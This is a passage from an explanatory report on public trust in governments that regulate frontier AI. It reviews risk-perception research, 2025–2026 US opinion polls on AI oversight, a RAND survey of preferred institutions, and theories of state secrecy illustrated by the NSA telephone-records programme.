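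An engineer who expects a regulator to leak a report, or to use it against a company the government dislikes, has a similar reason to keep quiet. A legal duty to report, with protection for whistleblowers, might overcome that reluctance. But some engineers would go to a journalist instead, and the regulator would learn of the problem only when everyone else did.

### Judging the overseer

Most people cannot test whether a model is safe, so, according to one influential theory, they judge the people in charge of it instead. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities managing it. When people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities saw smaller risks and larger benefits. Trust had no significant relationship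 with either for hazards people knew a lot about.

If this is right, trust should matter a great deal for AI, which few people understand. But the theory's claim about knowledge has not held up well. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the study in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, with 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands and 33 hazards. They preregistered the replication, recording their plan before analysing the results. Trust in the authorities still went with lower perceived risk, but the link was slightly stronger where people felt well informed, the opposite of the original finding.

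In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Pauer and colleagues found that trust mattered slightly more where people felt they had too little personal control over a hazard. This was clearest for hazards that people met often. The finding suggests that people look to the authorities because they depend on them, whether or not they feel ignorant about the hazard.

AI was not among the 33 hazards, and social media was probably the closest to it. Participants felt they knew more about social media than about any other hazard except smoking, but their confidence in the authorities was lower only for lobbying and climate change. So people who use chatbots every day may still judge AI partly by who is supposed to supervise it.

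These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. People who find a technology frightening may come to distrust its regulators as a result. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed the field two decades after his own study and concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group. He also noted that most of the studies were surveys, which reveal little about causes.

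### Easier to lose than to gain

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust in those who manage risks is fragile. He asked people how different news about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, lowered trust far more than good news, such as a year without reported problems, raised it. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle. He recorded how people expected to react to imagined events, which may differ from how they react to real ones.

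Slovic saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy rather than a result of public ignorance. He thought technological and social changes that destroy trust made these conflicts worse.

Later studies found the same pattern but explained much of it differently. In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news had more effect than good news overall, but British opinion already leaned against the technology. People with clear views on either side mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Among people with middling attitudes, bad news still had more effect.

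*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found a similar persistence in two surveys about the nuclear and food industries. People who distrusted the industry at the start reported less trust than others after both good and bad news, and they considered the bad news more informative. The asymmetry between good and bad news therefore seems most reliable for people who have not made up their minds. An AI agency could lose these people through one visible failure, while its committed opponents would discount its successes.

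One institution's mistake can also reduce trust in others. Dawson, Bista and Wilson (2025), in *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, studied how people react when institutions make errors about food regulation or COVID-19 precautions. People mostly seemed to judge each source separately, but in several cases an error by one source lowered trust in all of them. A false assurance from an AI company might therefore reduce trust in a regulator that never endorsed it.

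### When governments use AI themselves

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how people react when their own government hands work to AI. The experiment concerns governments using AI rather than controlling the companies that make it, but it measured trust in government directly and randomly assigned the information each participant received.

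They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, covering tax, welfare benefits and the assessment of risk in bail decisions. Each description came in five versions:

- Human officials did the work.
- AI did the work and brought benefits such as greater efficiency.
- AI brought the same benefits, but the government came to depend on it and lost its own expertise.
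- AI brought the same benefits, but people could not fully challenge its decisions.
- AI brought the same benefits, but it was hard to see how it reached its decisions.

Compared with describing human officials, describing the benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 (0.36 standard deviations). But it also raised people's sense of losing control over the government by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (0.25 standard deviations).

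All three warnings lowered trust below its level among people who read about human officials. The sense of lost control averaged 4.14 in that group and between 5.36 and 5.43 in the groups that read a warning, a difference of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. Among people who read about dependence on AI, 81.6 per cent scored above the middle of the scale, compared with 45.4 per cent of those who read about human officials. About two-thirds of the people who read any of the warnings wanted the state to use less AI.

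A short warning thus outweighed the benefits described in the same text, which fits Slovic's asymmetry. But no participants read an equally negative description of human officials, who can also be opaque and hard to challenge, so part of the effect may be a reaction to bad news of any kind. Participants answered right after reading, so their answers are little evidence of how long the effect lasts.

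Wuttke and colleagues describe a possible long-term result they call "failure by success", in which a government expands its use of AI because the early results are good, and the public then notices the risks. Something similar could happen to a regulator that works quickly because it relies on the companies' own experts, gives few reasons and allows no appeal. It may look efficient until people learn how it operates. No one has tested whether they would react as strongly to these faults in a regulator as in a government computer system.

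### If only a few companies have to obey

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still deny that governments need public trust to control frontier AI. If control means making a handful of firms obey, research on Chicago drivers is irrelevant. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they have offices and data centres that officials can find and a great deal to lose if they defy the state. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June 2026, nobody had to persuade millions of people to comply.

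In the short run, this objection is largely right. A government that can block a company's exports or contracts can often make it comply within days, even if most voters distrust the government. When Anthropic resisted the Pentagon in their dispute, the outcome depended on how judges interpreted two procurement laws and the Constitution, and public opinion had no formal role.

A policy lasts only if companies comply with it and later governments want to enforce it. A new administration can drop a case, cut an agency's budget or repeal its powers, and large companies can afford to lobby for years. Politicians take a greater risk in weakening an agency that voters trust. If hardly anyone trusts the agency, cutting it is easy and may even be popular.

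Public sympathy does not guarantee that a policy will survive, however. An opinion article in IPS Journal, a magazine on international politics, notes that frustration with the American tax system unites Republicans and Democrats. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency nevertheless dismantled Direct File, a free service for filing taxes online, siding with tax-preparation companies that had lobbied to protect their business. Some technical rules, meanwhile, last for decades without public trust because hardly anyone notices them. Trust probably matters most for policies that are both visible and costly to a powerful industry, and control of frontier AI is likely to be both.

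The effect of distrust also depends on whom the public distrusts. The IPS Journal article argues that distrust tends to produce demands for stricter regulation, as it did for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, public opposition led Germany to close its nuclear power plants. Distrust of AI companies could therefore help keep government control in place, while distrust of the government weakens it. A voter who distrusts both might support strict rules one year and, the next year, a candidate who promises to abolish the regulator.

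Few people have to comply with controls on advanced AI now, but that may change. More firms may learn to build models as capable as today's best, and people whom regulators cannot identify may run copies on their own machines. Control would then depend much more on voluntary compliance. A government that had spent the early years forcing a few firms to obey and ignoring what everyone else thought would have to start earning trust when it already needed it.

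### Trust in the wrong overseer

More trust is not always better, because people are right not to trust an incompetent or dishonest institution. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that the aim should be trustworthiness. To place their trust well, people need evidence about whether a particular institution is honest, competent and reliable in the task at hand.

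Misplaced trust in an AI regulator could be dangerous. Pauer and colleagues found that people who trust the authorities tend to see less risk, so if the regulator tests models badly, its assurances may make the public less careful with a risky model. Fair treatment can mislead people too. An agency could hold courteous hearings, listen to everyone and then do what a favoured company wanted all along. If Tyler is right, many participants would still leave more willing to accept the decision.

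*The Social Amplification of Risk Framework* (Bearth and Siegrist, 2021) questions the habit of treating low public trust as a deficit. Distrust of an AI agency may be an accurate judgement of its record. If so, the agency needs to do its job better before anyone tries to improve its reputation.

A trustworthy agency might have to accept less trust for a while. It would publish the cases where it wrongly cleared a dangerous model as well as those where it rightly stopped one, and if Slovic's asymmetry holds, undecided readers would give the mistakes more weight. An agency that cared only about its approval ratings would therefore have a good reason to hide its mistakes.

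## Whom does the public trust to control AI?

Most Americans want their government to regulate AI more, but most doubt that it will regulate AI well. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65 per cent of adult citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the February survey behind Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 67 per cent had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate the technology, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*.

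If both figures are right, between 32 and 65 per cent of Americans held both views (the minimum is 65 + 67 − 100). So the pattern cannot come only from two separate camps, one that wants regulation and another that distrusts the government.

### More rules, from a government people doubt

Demand for regulation was still high in October, when two-thirds of adults in a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Only 22 per cent said it was doing about the right amount. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 54 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats wanted more regulation. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, put the share wanting more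 at 66 per cent, up six points since December 2025. Even among people who said they love AI, 57 per cent wanted more regulation.

People still seem to support AI rules when a survey mentions a drawback. In a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, Gallup found that 80 per cent would maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. But people may find it easier to support "maintaining" rules than adding new ones. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a similar balance in September, when more people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, but very few wanted to stop it, and most thought America had to develop it faster than China.

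Most Americans lack confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Fox News (2026) reported in January that 63 per cent of registered voters lacked confidence that it could do so properly, a figure that had hardly changed since 2023. In May, two-thirds of adults said government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

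In Pew's survey, 59 per cent of people had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, a slightly smaller share than lacked confidence in the government to regulate it. The two figures are not directly comparable, because developing a product responsibly and regulating an industry are different tasks. Still, they make it unlikely that people want government regulation simply because they trust the government more.

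### Government, companies or outside experts

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 61 per cent of voters said some part of government should oversee AI. State governments were chosen by 26 per cent, Congress by 24 and the president by 11. The technology industry was the most common single answer, at 28 per cent, because the poll split government into three options.

Georgia's voters gave a similar answer ten months later. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), nearly seven in ten likely voters thought the US government should do more to regulate AI, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. A choice between these two options hides anyone who wants both. Julie Durham, a Republican from Toccoa, told the newspaper that the government and the companies should both be accountable, and in September CBS News found that Americans generally wanted the two to share responsibility.

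Many people prefer somebody else altogether. Navigator Research let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI:

- 48 per cent chose independent experts outside government and the industry.
- 33 per cent chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration.
- 21 per cent chose AI companies.
- 21 per cent chose an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations.
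- 17 per cent trusted none of the bodies on the list.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asked who should decide how such systems develop. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked highest, ahead of AI companies.

Experts are an attractive answer partly because the question leaves out how they would get their power. Independent scientists cannot order a company to withdraw a model unless a legislature lets them, and someone has to appoint and pay them. An expert panel chosen by the president might be less popular than the general idea of an expert panel.

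### Neither party

More Americans trust neither party to handle AI well than favour either one. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 39 per cent of adults in AP-NORC's September poll trusted neither party to do a good job, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans. Nearly two in ten trusted both equally, according to the Associated Press's report in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle AI.

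Polls differ on which party is ahead on AI. NBC News found the parties level in early March, with the Republicans on 20 per cent and the Democrats on 19, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the survey, called the issue "up for grabs". *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that Fox News had the Democrats ahead by 51 to 46 in April. In the October poll by ABC and its partners, 26 per cent chose the Democrats, 19 per cent the Republicans and 49 per cent neither party.

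The Fox result looks so different because 97 per cent of voters named a party. In an ABC poll the same month, about half of adults trusted neither party. Fox interviewed registered voters and ABC interviewed all adults, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Many people will apparently name a party when they can't easily decline, so the 51 per cent who named the Democrats do not necessarily trust them.

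The autumn polls conflict less than they seem to. AP-NORC's two-point Democratic lead is within sampling error and ABC's seven-point lead probably is not, but chance could account for most of the five-point difference. Democrats may also have gained ground, since ABC had the parties roughly level in April. The share answering "neither" may be larger in ABC's poll because the two polls offered different answers. Nearly two in ten people told AP-NORC they trusted both parties equally, while only about 6 per cent of ABC's sample chose none of its three main answers.

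The table gives the wording in brief.

| Poll and dates | Sample | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI? | Industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, no regulation about 10% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | How confident are you that the federal government can properly regulate AI? | A great deal or some confidence 36%, little or none 63% |
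| Pew, via the University of Georgia, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | How confident are you that the US government can regulate AI? | Little or no confidence 67% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done too much or too little to regulate AI? | Too little 65% |
| NBC News, via Newsmax, 27 February–3 March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Which party is better at handling AI? | Republicans 20%, Democrats 19%, neither 33%, about the same 24% |
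| Fox News, via Balara, 17–20 April 2026 | 1,001 registered voters | Which party would better handle AI? | Democrats 51%, Republicans 46% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 13–15 May 2026 | 2,064 adults | Will government policy make sure AI is used appropriately? | Probably or certainly not, two-thirds |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Should the government restrict or promote AI? | More for restricting than promoting |
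| AP-NORC, via Labow, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Which party do you trust to do a better job handling AI? | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 7–15 October 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Should the government do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves? | Government, nearly 70% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, via The Pulse of NH, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? Which party do you trust to handle it? | Not enough, two-thirds; Democrats 26%, Republicans 19%, neither 49% |

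### The RAND study of institutions

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, looked more closely at the kind of institution people would trust. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through the RAND Corporation's standing survey, the American Life Panel, and weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, race, education and income.

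They first asked how important it is that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, those that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent answered six or higher and 48 per cent answered ten. They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Each person chose one answer from a randomly ordered list: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above.

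Respondents overwhelmingly wanted oversight, but their most common answer about who should provide it was "none of the above." The two kinds of partnership together received more than half of the choices among the arrangements offered, while the US government and private firms had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. That is plausible, but people who had thought hard about every option and distrusted them all could also have chosen it. Their question was also about managing and operating an AI system, which is the job of a developer or a public laboratory. A person might want a partnership to run the models and the government to regulate the partnership. The study is therefore better evidence of who people want to hold the most capable systems than of who they want to write the rules.

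The researchers used a multinomial logit model to find out what predicted people's choices. It estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of choosing a particular arrangement over "none of the above", holding the other characteristics constant. Exponentiating a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change, so a coefficient of 0.208 multiplies them by about 1.23.

With each extra point on a ten-point scale of how much people cared about monitoring AI, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by about 23 per cent and the odds of choosing the US government by about 12 per cent. The odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9 per cent and the odds of choosing no oversight by about 27 per cent.

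Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14 per cent and private firms by about 11 per cent, but had no significant effect on the odds of choosing either kind of partnership. People who thought it important for the United States to lead were more likely to choose every arrangement, including a multinational one. They may want the United States to stay ahead without wanting the US government to supervise AI alone.

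Choices also varied with income, sex and age. Compared with people in households earning under $25,000 a year, those in households earning $100,000 or more had nearly three times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership and more than twice the odds of choosing a multinational one. Men had about 2.6 times women's odds of choosing a public-private partnership or private firms. Every older generation was more likely than Generation Z (people born from 1995) to choose private firms. Income and sex made no significant difference to support for the US government. A public-private partnership might therefore appeal most to people who already have money and influence, which is a reason not to treat its overall popularity as consent from everyone it would affect.

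### Why people ask a government they doubt

People can consistently want AI regulation and distrust the government to regulate, and some may doubt its willingness more than its competence. CBS News asked in May whether government policy would make sure that AI is used appropriately, and anyone who expected no policy at all would answer no. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that President Trump's approach was to let AI companies "do whatever they want". Stricter regulation would give someone like her less reason for distrust, but it might not reassure someone who thinks officials are incompetent or too close to the companies.

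The polls combine these groups, and they also don't measure perceived legitimacy. Pollsters ask whether the government will do well, whether it should do more and which party would be better, but not whether the government has the right to block a model or command a company. Demand for regulation suggests that most people accept some government role, but it doesn't show how they would judge a particular order. Someone who wants Congress to pass a strict law may object to a president acting without one.

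Party loyalty explains much of who doubts the government. In June 2025, with Trump in office, 52 per cent of Republicans were confident that the government could regulate AI, compared with 30 per cent of Democrats, according to Fox News' *Voter sentiment on AI improves, but skepticism remains*. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found a similar gap that March, with 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusting the United States to regulate AI effectively. The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 54 per cent of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted to do the same. Democrats clearly did not oppose every government regulator, though the EU's stricter rules may have appealed to them.

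Trust in the federal government has shifted along party lines on other subjects. AP-NORC (2026) and the data organisation USAFacts found that the share of Americans who strongly trust federal information about health care fell from 26 to 16 per cent between 2024 and 2026, and that Democrats lost confidence especially sharply across the subjects surveyed. Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but Republicans' views have since become more favourable and Democrats' much less favourable, according to the Axios Harris reputation rankings (The Washington Times, 2026).

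However, party does not explain why confidence is so low overall. Only about half of Republicans trusted a government led by their own president, and independents were the least confident group in Fox's June 2025 poll, at 25 per cent. Fox's overall figure also stayed roughly level from 2023, when Joe Biden was president, to 2026. Republicans may have gained confidence while Democrats lost it, leaving the total about the same, but neither administration had the confidence of most voters. The next change of party in the presidency will be a better test. If Democrats' confidence then jumps and Republicans' falls, it will show that many respondents were judging the president.

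Weakly held opinions explain another part of the results. Pew found that 47 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI in March 2025, and that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in its government to do so in February 2026. Much of this change probably comes from differences between the two questions. Fox News asked about confidence in both its polls, and the share without it barely changed, from 62 per cent in June 2025 to 63 per cent in January 2026. In 2025, Pew asked about "trust" in the United States alongside the European Union and China, and a comparison with China may have made the United States look better.

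Experience with AI may not settle people's views either. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) quotes the researcher Ognyanova as saying that use seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may give a firm answer to a question about licensing without having thought about it. The Rutgers team surveyed 5,154 people online, using quotas rather than a random sample. Weighting can make such a sample match the population by age or education, but it cannot guarantee that people who join online surveys think about AI as everyone else does.

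The two main findings depend much less on how questions are worded. Between February and October 2026, three pollsters using different questions found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation. Fox, CBS and Pew found that between 63 and 67 per cent doubted the government. People's choice of regulator varies much more, depending on how many options they are given and whether they can decline to choose. A politician could reasonably claim public support for stricter rules, but not for giving a particular agency or party responsibility for them.

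### Trust in other governments

Other rich democracies have had similar doubts. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a February 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG that measured confidence in government to regulate AI. Confidence was 49 per cent in the United States, 47 in Japan and 45 in the United Kingdom, but 60 per cent in Singapore, 70 in India and 86 in China. When the study appeared, ChatGPT had been public for less than three months and most governments had hardly begun to regulate AI, so the answers probably reflect general confidence in each government more than anything it had done with AI.

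Some of the high trust that surveys find in authoritarian states may be caution, because people may doubt that their answers are anonymous. Researchers can check for this with a list experiment. They give half of the participants a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to regulate AI". Participants report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. If that share is well below the share who agree when asked directly, some people are overstating their trust.

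Citizens may also sincerely trust a regulator because censors have removed reports of its failures. Bernard Williams's test would discount this trust because the government helped to produce it. But Chinese respondents may also have a sound reason for confidence, since their government can plainly make companies obey. When a survey asks whether the government *can* regulate AI, the answers reflect belief in that power as well as any belief that the government will use it fairly.

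Fear and censorship are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because India holds competitive elections and its figure was still 70 per cent. People there may have been more optimistic about technology or the government, or more inclined to give favourable answers in surveys.

Most of a government's citizens can trust it to regulate AI while few people abroad do, even though its decisions may affect them too. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 81 per cent of Republicans and 73 per cent of Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI effectively.

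## How does secrecy affect the legitimacy of control?

A government that controls advanced AI will keep some of its work secret, because publishing everything would help criminals and foreign spies. A 2026 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog describes two problems with such secrecy. People cannot hold officials to account for acts they do not know about, and they lose their say in the policies that bind them. Both problems weaken normative legitimacy. But people cannot resent decisions they do not know about, so perceived legitimacy may not suffer while the secret lasts.

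### The publicity test

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that actions affecting other people's rights "are wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", in the translation used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). A maxim is the principle behind an act. To apply Kant's test, an official imagines announcing the principle and asks whether the announcement would defeat its purpose. Suppose a regulator says it is testing a foreign company's model for safety, but is really delaying it so that a domestic company can catch up. The policy fails the test because, if the regulator admitted this, the foreign company would sue and its government might retaliate.

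A policy can pass Kant's publicity test and still be unjust. Kant observed that a ruler with irresistible power can announce harsh rules without weakening them, so a more powerful government can openly admit to more injustice.

The result of Kant's publicity test also depends on how generally the official states the principle. If police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, they would find an empty house, but nobody thinks this makes the raid unjust. Police can announce the broader principle that they may raid criminals without warning and still carry out the raids. An AI regulator could similarly announce that it inspects data centres without notice. But it could also adopt the principle "we do whatever security requires", which would pass the test and permit almost anything. Kant gave no rule for choosing the right level of generality.

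*The Publicity Principle* (1996), by the American legal philosopher David Luban, sets Kant against an older tradition, from Plato to Machiavelli, that treated lies as a normal tool of government. Luban suggested that when publicity would defeat a policy, this is a sign of injustice only if people would obstruct the policy at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The mafia has no such grounds for hiding from the police, while the foreign company has good grounds to sue. He also thought that officials are most likely to make policies that could withstand publicity if they expect those policies to become public. On this reading, officials should expect a real audience at some point, not just imagine one.

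The American political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that some policies work only if they are secret. The public cannot consent to a policy it does not know about, but asking for its consent would reveal the secret. Thompson proposed that citizens decide in public what kinds of secrets officials may keep, and that officials then keep particular secrets within those limits.

Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, thinks Thompson may be relying on hypothetical consent, the idea that citizens would agree to a secret policy if they had the chance. She justifies secrecy by legislation instead. People disagree about which government information they need, so a democratic legislature has to decide, and a law that opens some records also sets out which ones stay closed. Mokrosinska's example is a 2013 case in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against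 Serbia, whose intelligence agency had refused to give a campaign group information that the country's information commissioner had ordered it to release.

This gives secrecy a democratic basis, but it lets the state set the limits of a right that people hold against it. It also means that officials need more than an urgent reason for secrecy. In a later paper, *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska argues that necessity alone does not make secrecy legitimate.

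### What an AI regulator has reason to hide

Officials have strong reasons to keep some things about frontier AI secret, most clearly model weights. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's supervision, and nobody can recall the copy. A government that holds weights for testing becomes another target for thieves, so it also has reason to hide how it stores them.

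If a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, publishing the flaw helps attackers only until the software's maker has fixed it and the hospitals have installed the fix. After that, publication does little harm and may help other programmers. Dangerous biological knowledge has no such end date, because the human body cannot be patched like software. Publishing even the questions that a model answered too well could teach a reader something dangerous.

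Governments may also need secrecy to protect intelligence sources. If an informant in a foreign laboratory warns a government that someone plans to misuse a model, an honest public account of why the government acted could get the informant killed and deter others from coming forward.

Small disclosures can also add up. Pozen (2010) accepts in *Deep Secrecy* that where outsiders know nothing, even a minor fact can be revealing, because they can combine it with others. Criminals learn where to look for weaknesses from an announcement that a model attacked a particular brand of file-sharing software. Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, and the test then measures what that model has memorized.

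These are good reasons to withhold technical content. They are much weaker reasons to hide the rule that officials applied, the legal power they used or the fact that they made a decision, since knowing which statute they relied on doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A case described by Rost shows that technical content can stay secret while the rules for its use are public. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a sentencing program whose method was a trade secret, but it required written warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence. Anyone could read these rules, although defendants still could not check their own scores.

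*Secret Law* (2018), an article in Georgetown's law journal, proposes as one principle for reform that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law. American AI policy has not always met this standard. The White House runs a voluntary process for evaluating the cyber risks of advanced models. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* in September 2026 that the White House had refused to disclose much about it. AI companies, Congress, allied governments and the public therefore struggled to judge whether the process was useful, rigorous or fair. Disclosing the criteria and the procedure would let them judge much of this without revealing any vulnerabilities.

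Sometimes stating the reason for a decision would reveal its content. American agencies may then refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry finds this compatible with Kant's test if the public can discuss the permitted grounds for such refusals and someone checks how officials use them.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen's distinction between deep and shallow secrets explains why it matters that people know a decision exists. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that officials are withholding something, and deep if they do not. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele first used the terms for private disputes, such as those over contracts. Pozen applied them to governments and treated depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they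 find out.

If an agency announces that it has blocked a model but withholds the test results, the secret is shallow. Journalists can ask for the results, the developer's customers can complain, and a legislator can demand a briefing. If the agency privately tells a company not to release a model that nobody outside had heard of, the secret is deep, and none of these people know there is anything to object to. They also can't easily request the records or sue, because a freedom of information request has to describe the records sought and a lawsuit has to challenge a particular act.

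Deep secrecy also frees officials from having to give reasons. Pozen points out that defending it is paradoxical, because a policy that officials could explain to the people it affects would not need to be a deep secret. Meanwhile, those people will misread events, mistaking a deliberate act for an accident or blaming the wrong cause. Programmers who were waiting for the blocked model might conclude that its developer had run out of money.

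Control of AI is especially open to deep secrecy before a model's release, because no users lose access. An order against a model already in use is hard to hide. The unexplained June 2026 order against two Anthropic models could not have stayed a deep secret, because the models disappeared for everyone. A system that relied more on blocking models before release could attract fewer complaints because fewer people would know about the blocks.

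Pozen does not rule out all deep secrets. He considers them less objectionable when officials have clear authority to act, face a crisis, and pursue a narrow and uncontroversial aim, when disclosure would cause severe harm, and when officials later acknowledge what they did as fully and quickly as possible. He also thinks it matters who shares the secret, because a small group of like-minded officials is a poor stand-in for the public. In his view, a secret is more defensible if lawyers from another department know it, and more still if legislators do.

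His distinction has a limit because shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct, as Jenny-Brooke Condon pointed out in the Washington University Law Review. People may know that an agency is withholding its grounds for an order but have no way to tell whether those grounds exist.

### Courts, committees and leakers

Someone with access therefore has to check. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), which is mostly about American intelligence, Sagar doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He begins with a problem for Thompson's solution. Explaining why something must be secret can itself do damage, and the executive usually judges how much. It can then refuse to explain, or explain in terms too general to be useful. For about half a century, American governments refused to publish even the intelligence agencies' total budget, arguing that debate over one figure would soon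 expose the details.

Judges could look at the secret material, but American courts have mostly deferred to the executive. The Supreme Court reasoned in 1985 that the head of the CIA knew "the whole picture" and judges did not. A judge reviewing an order against a frontier model would probably have even more reason to defer, since the evidence would be technical as well as classified.

Legislative committees depend on the executive for information. Most members of the Senate's intelligence committee learned from the news media that President George W. Bush had authorised warrantless wiretaps. "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee," said one of them, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon.

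Sagar's main objection would remain even if committees had better access. A member of an ordinary committee who finds wrongdoing can tell the public, but a member of a secret one cannot, so the majority decides what comes out. That majority has a reason to protect the president if it belongs to his party, and to embarrass him if it belongs to the other. Sagar notes that legislatures and courts in some other countries, including Germany and Norway, saw more secret intelligence than their American counterparts. Yet a Council of Europe inquiry found that some European states had colluded in the unlawful secret transfer of detainees. Even when a committee does its work well, the public may be unable to tell, which leaves people no good reason to trust it.

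The same control over information can hinder later investigations. Officials destroyed documents during the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. The executive also decides when material is safe to declassify, and a new president may have his own reasons to keep a predecessor's papers closed.

Sagar concludes that democracies end up relying on leaks, which he finds unsatisfactory because oversight then depends on the judgement of private individuals and news organisations that nobody elected. Pozen also criticises leaks, calling them unreliable, partial and late. For example, the CIA's secret prisons had been running for perhaps four years when the Washington Post revealed them in 2005.

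Sagar shows that no single check is sufficient, but not that several together achieve little. A committee, a court and an inspector who answer to different people are harder to capture than any one of them alone. However, each can see only what the executive records and hands over.

### The telephone records

The American government's bulk collection of telephone records tested these checks. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, ordered telephone companies to give the NSA records of their customers' calls. The records contained numbers, times and durations, but not the conversations. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. It persuaded the court that everyone's call records were relevant because investigators might need to search them. The public could read the statute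 but had no access to this interpretation of it.

The NSA, the Justice Department, the court's judges, the companies and the congressional intelligence committees all knew. Pozen had noted that after a 2008 change in the law, four congressional committees received the court's significant rulings, while the public was guaranteed only aggregate statistics. Legislators could therefore already see what the public could not, which was a version of the arrangement he favoured. Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules prevented him from describing that interpretation. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then qualified his answer with "not wittingly".

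Secrecy also made surveillance hard to challenge in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the challengers could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Pozen had predicted this sort of failure, because people cannot prove what the government has successfully hidden from them.

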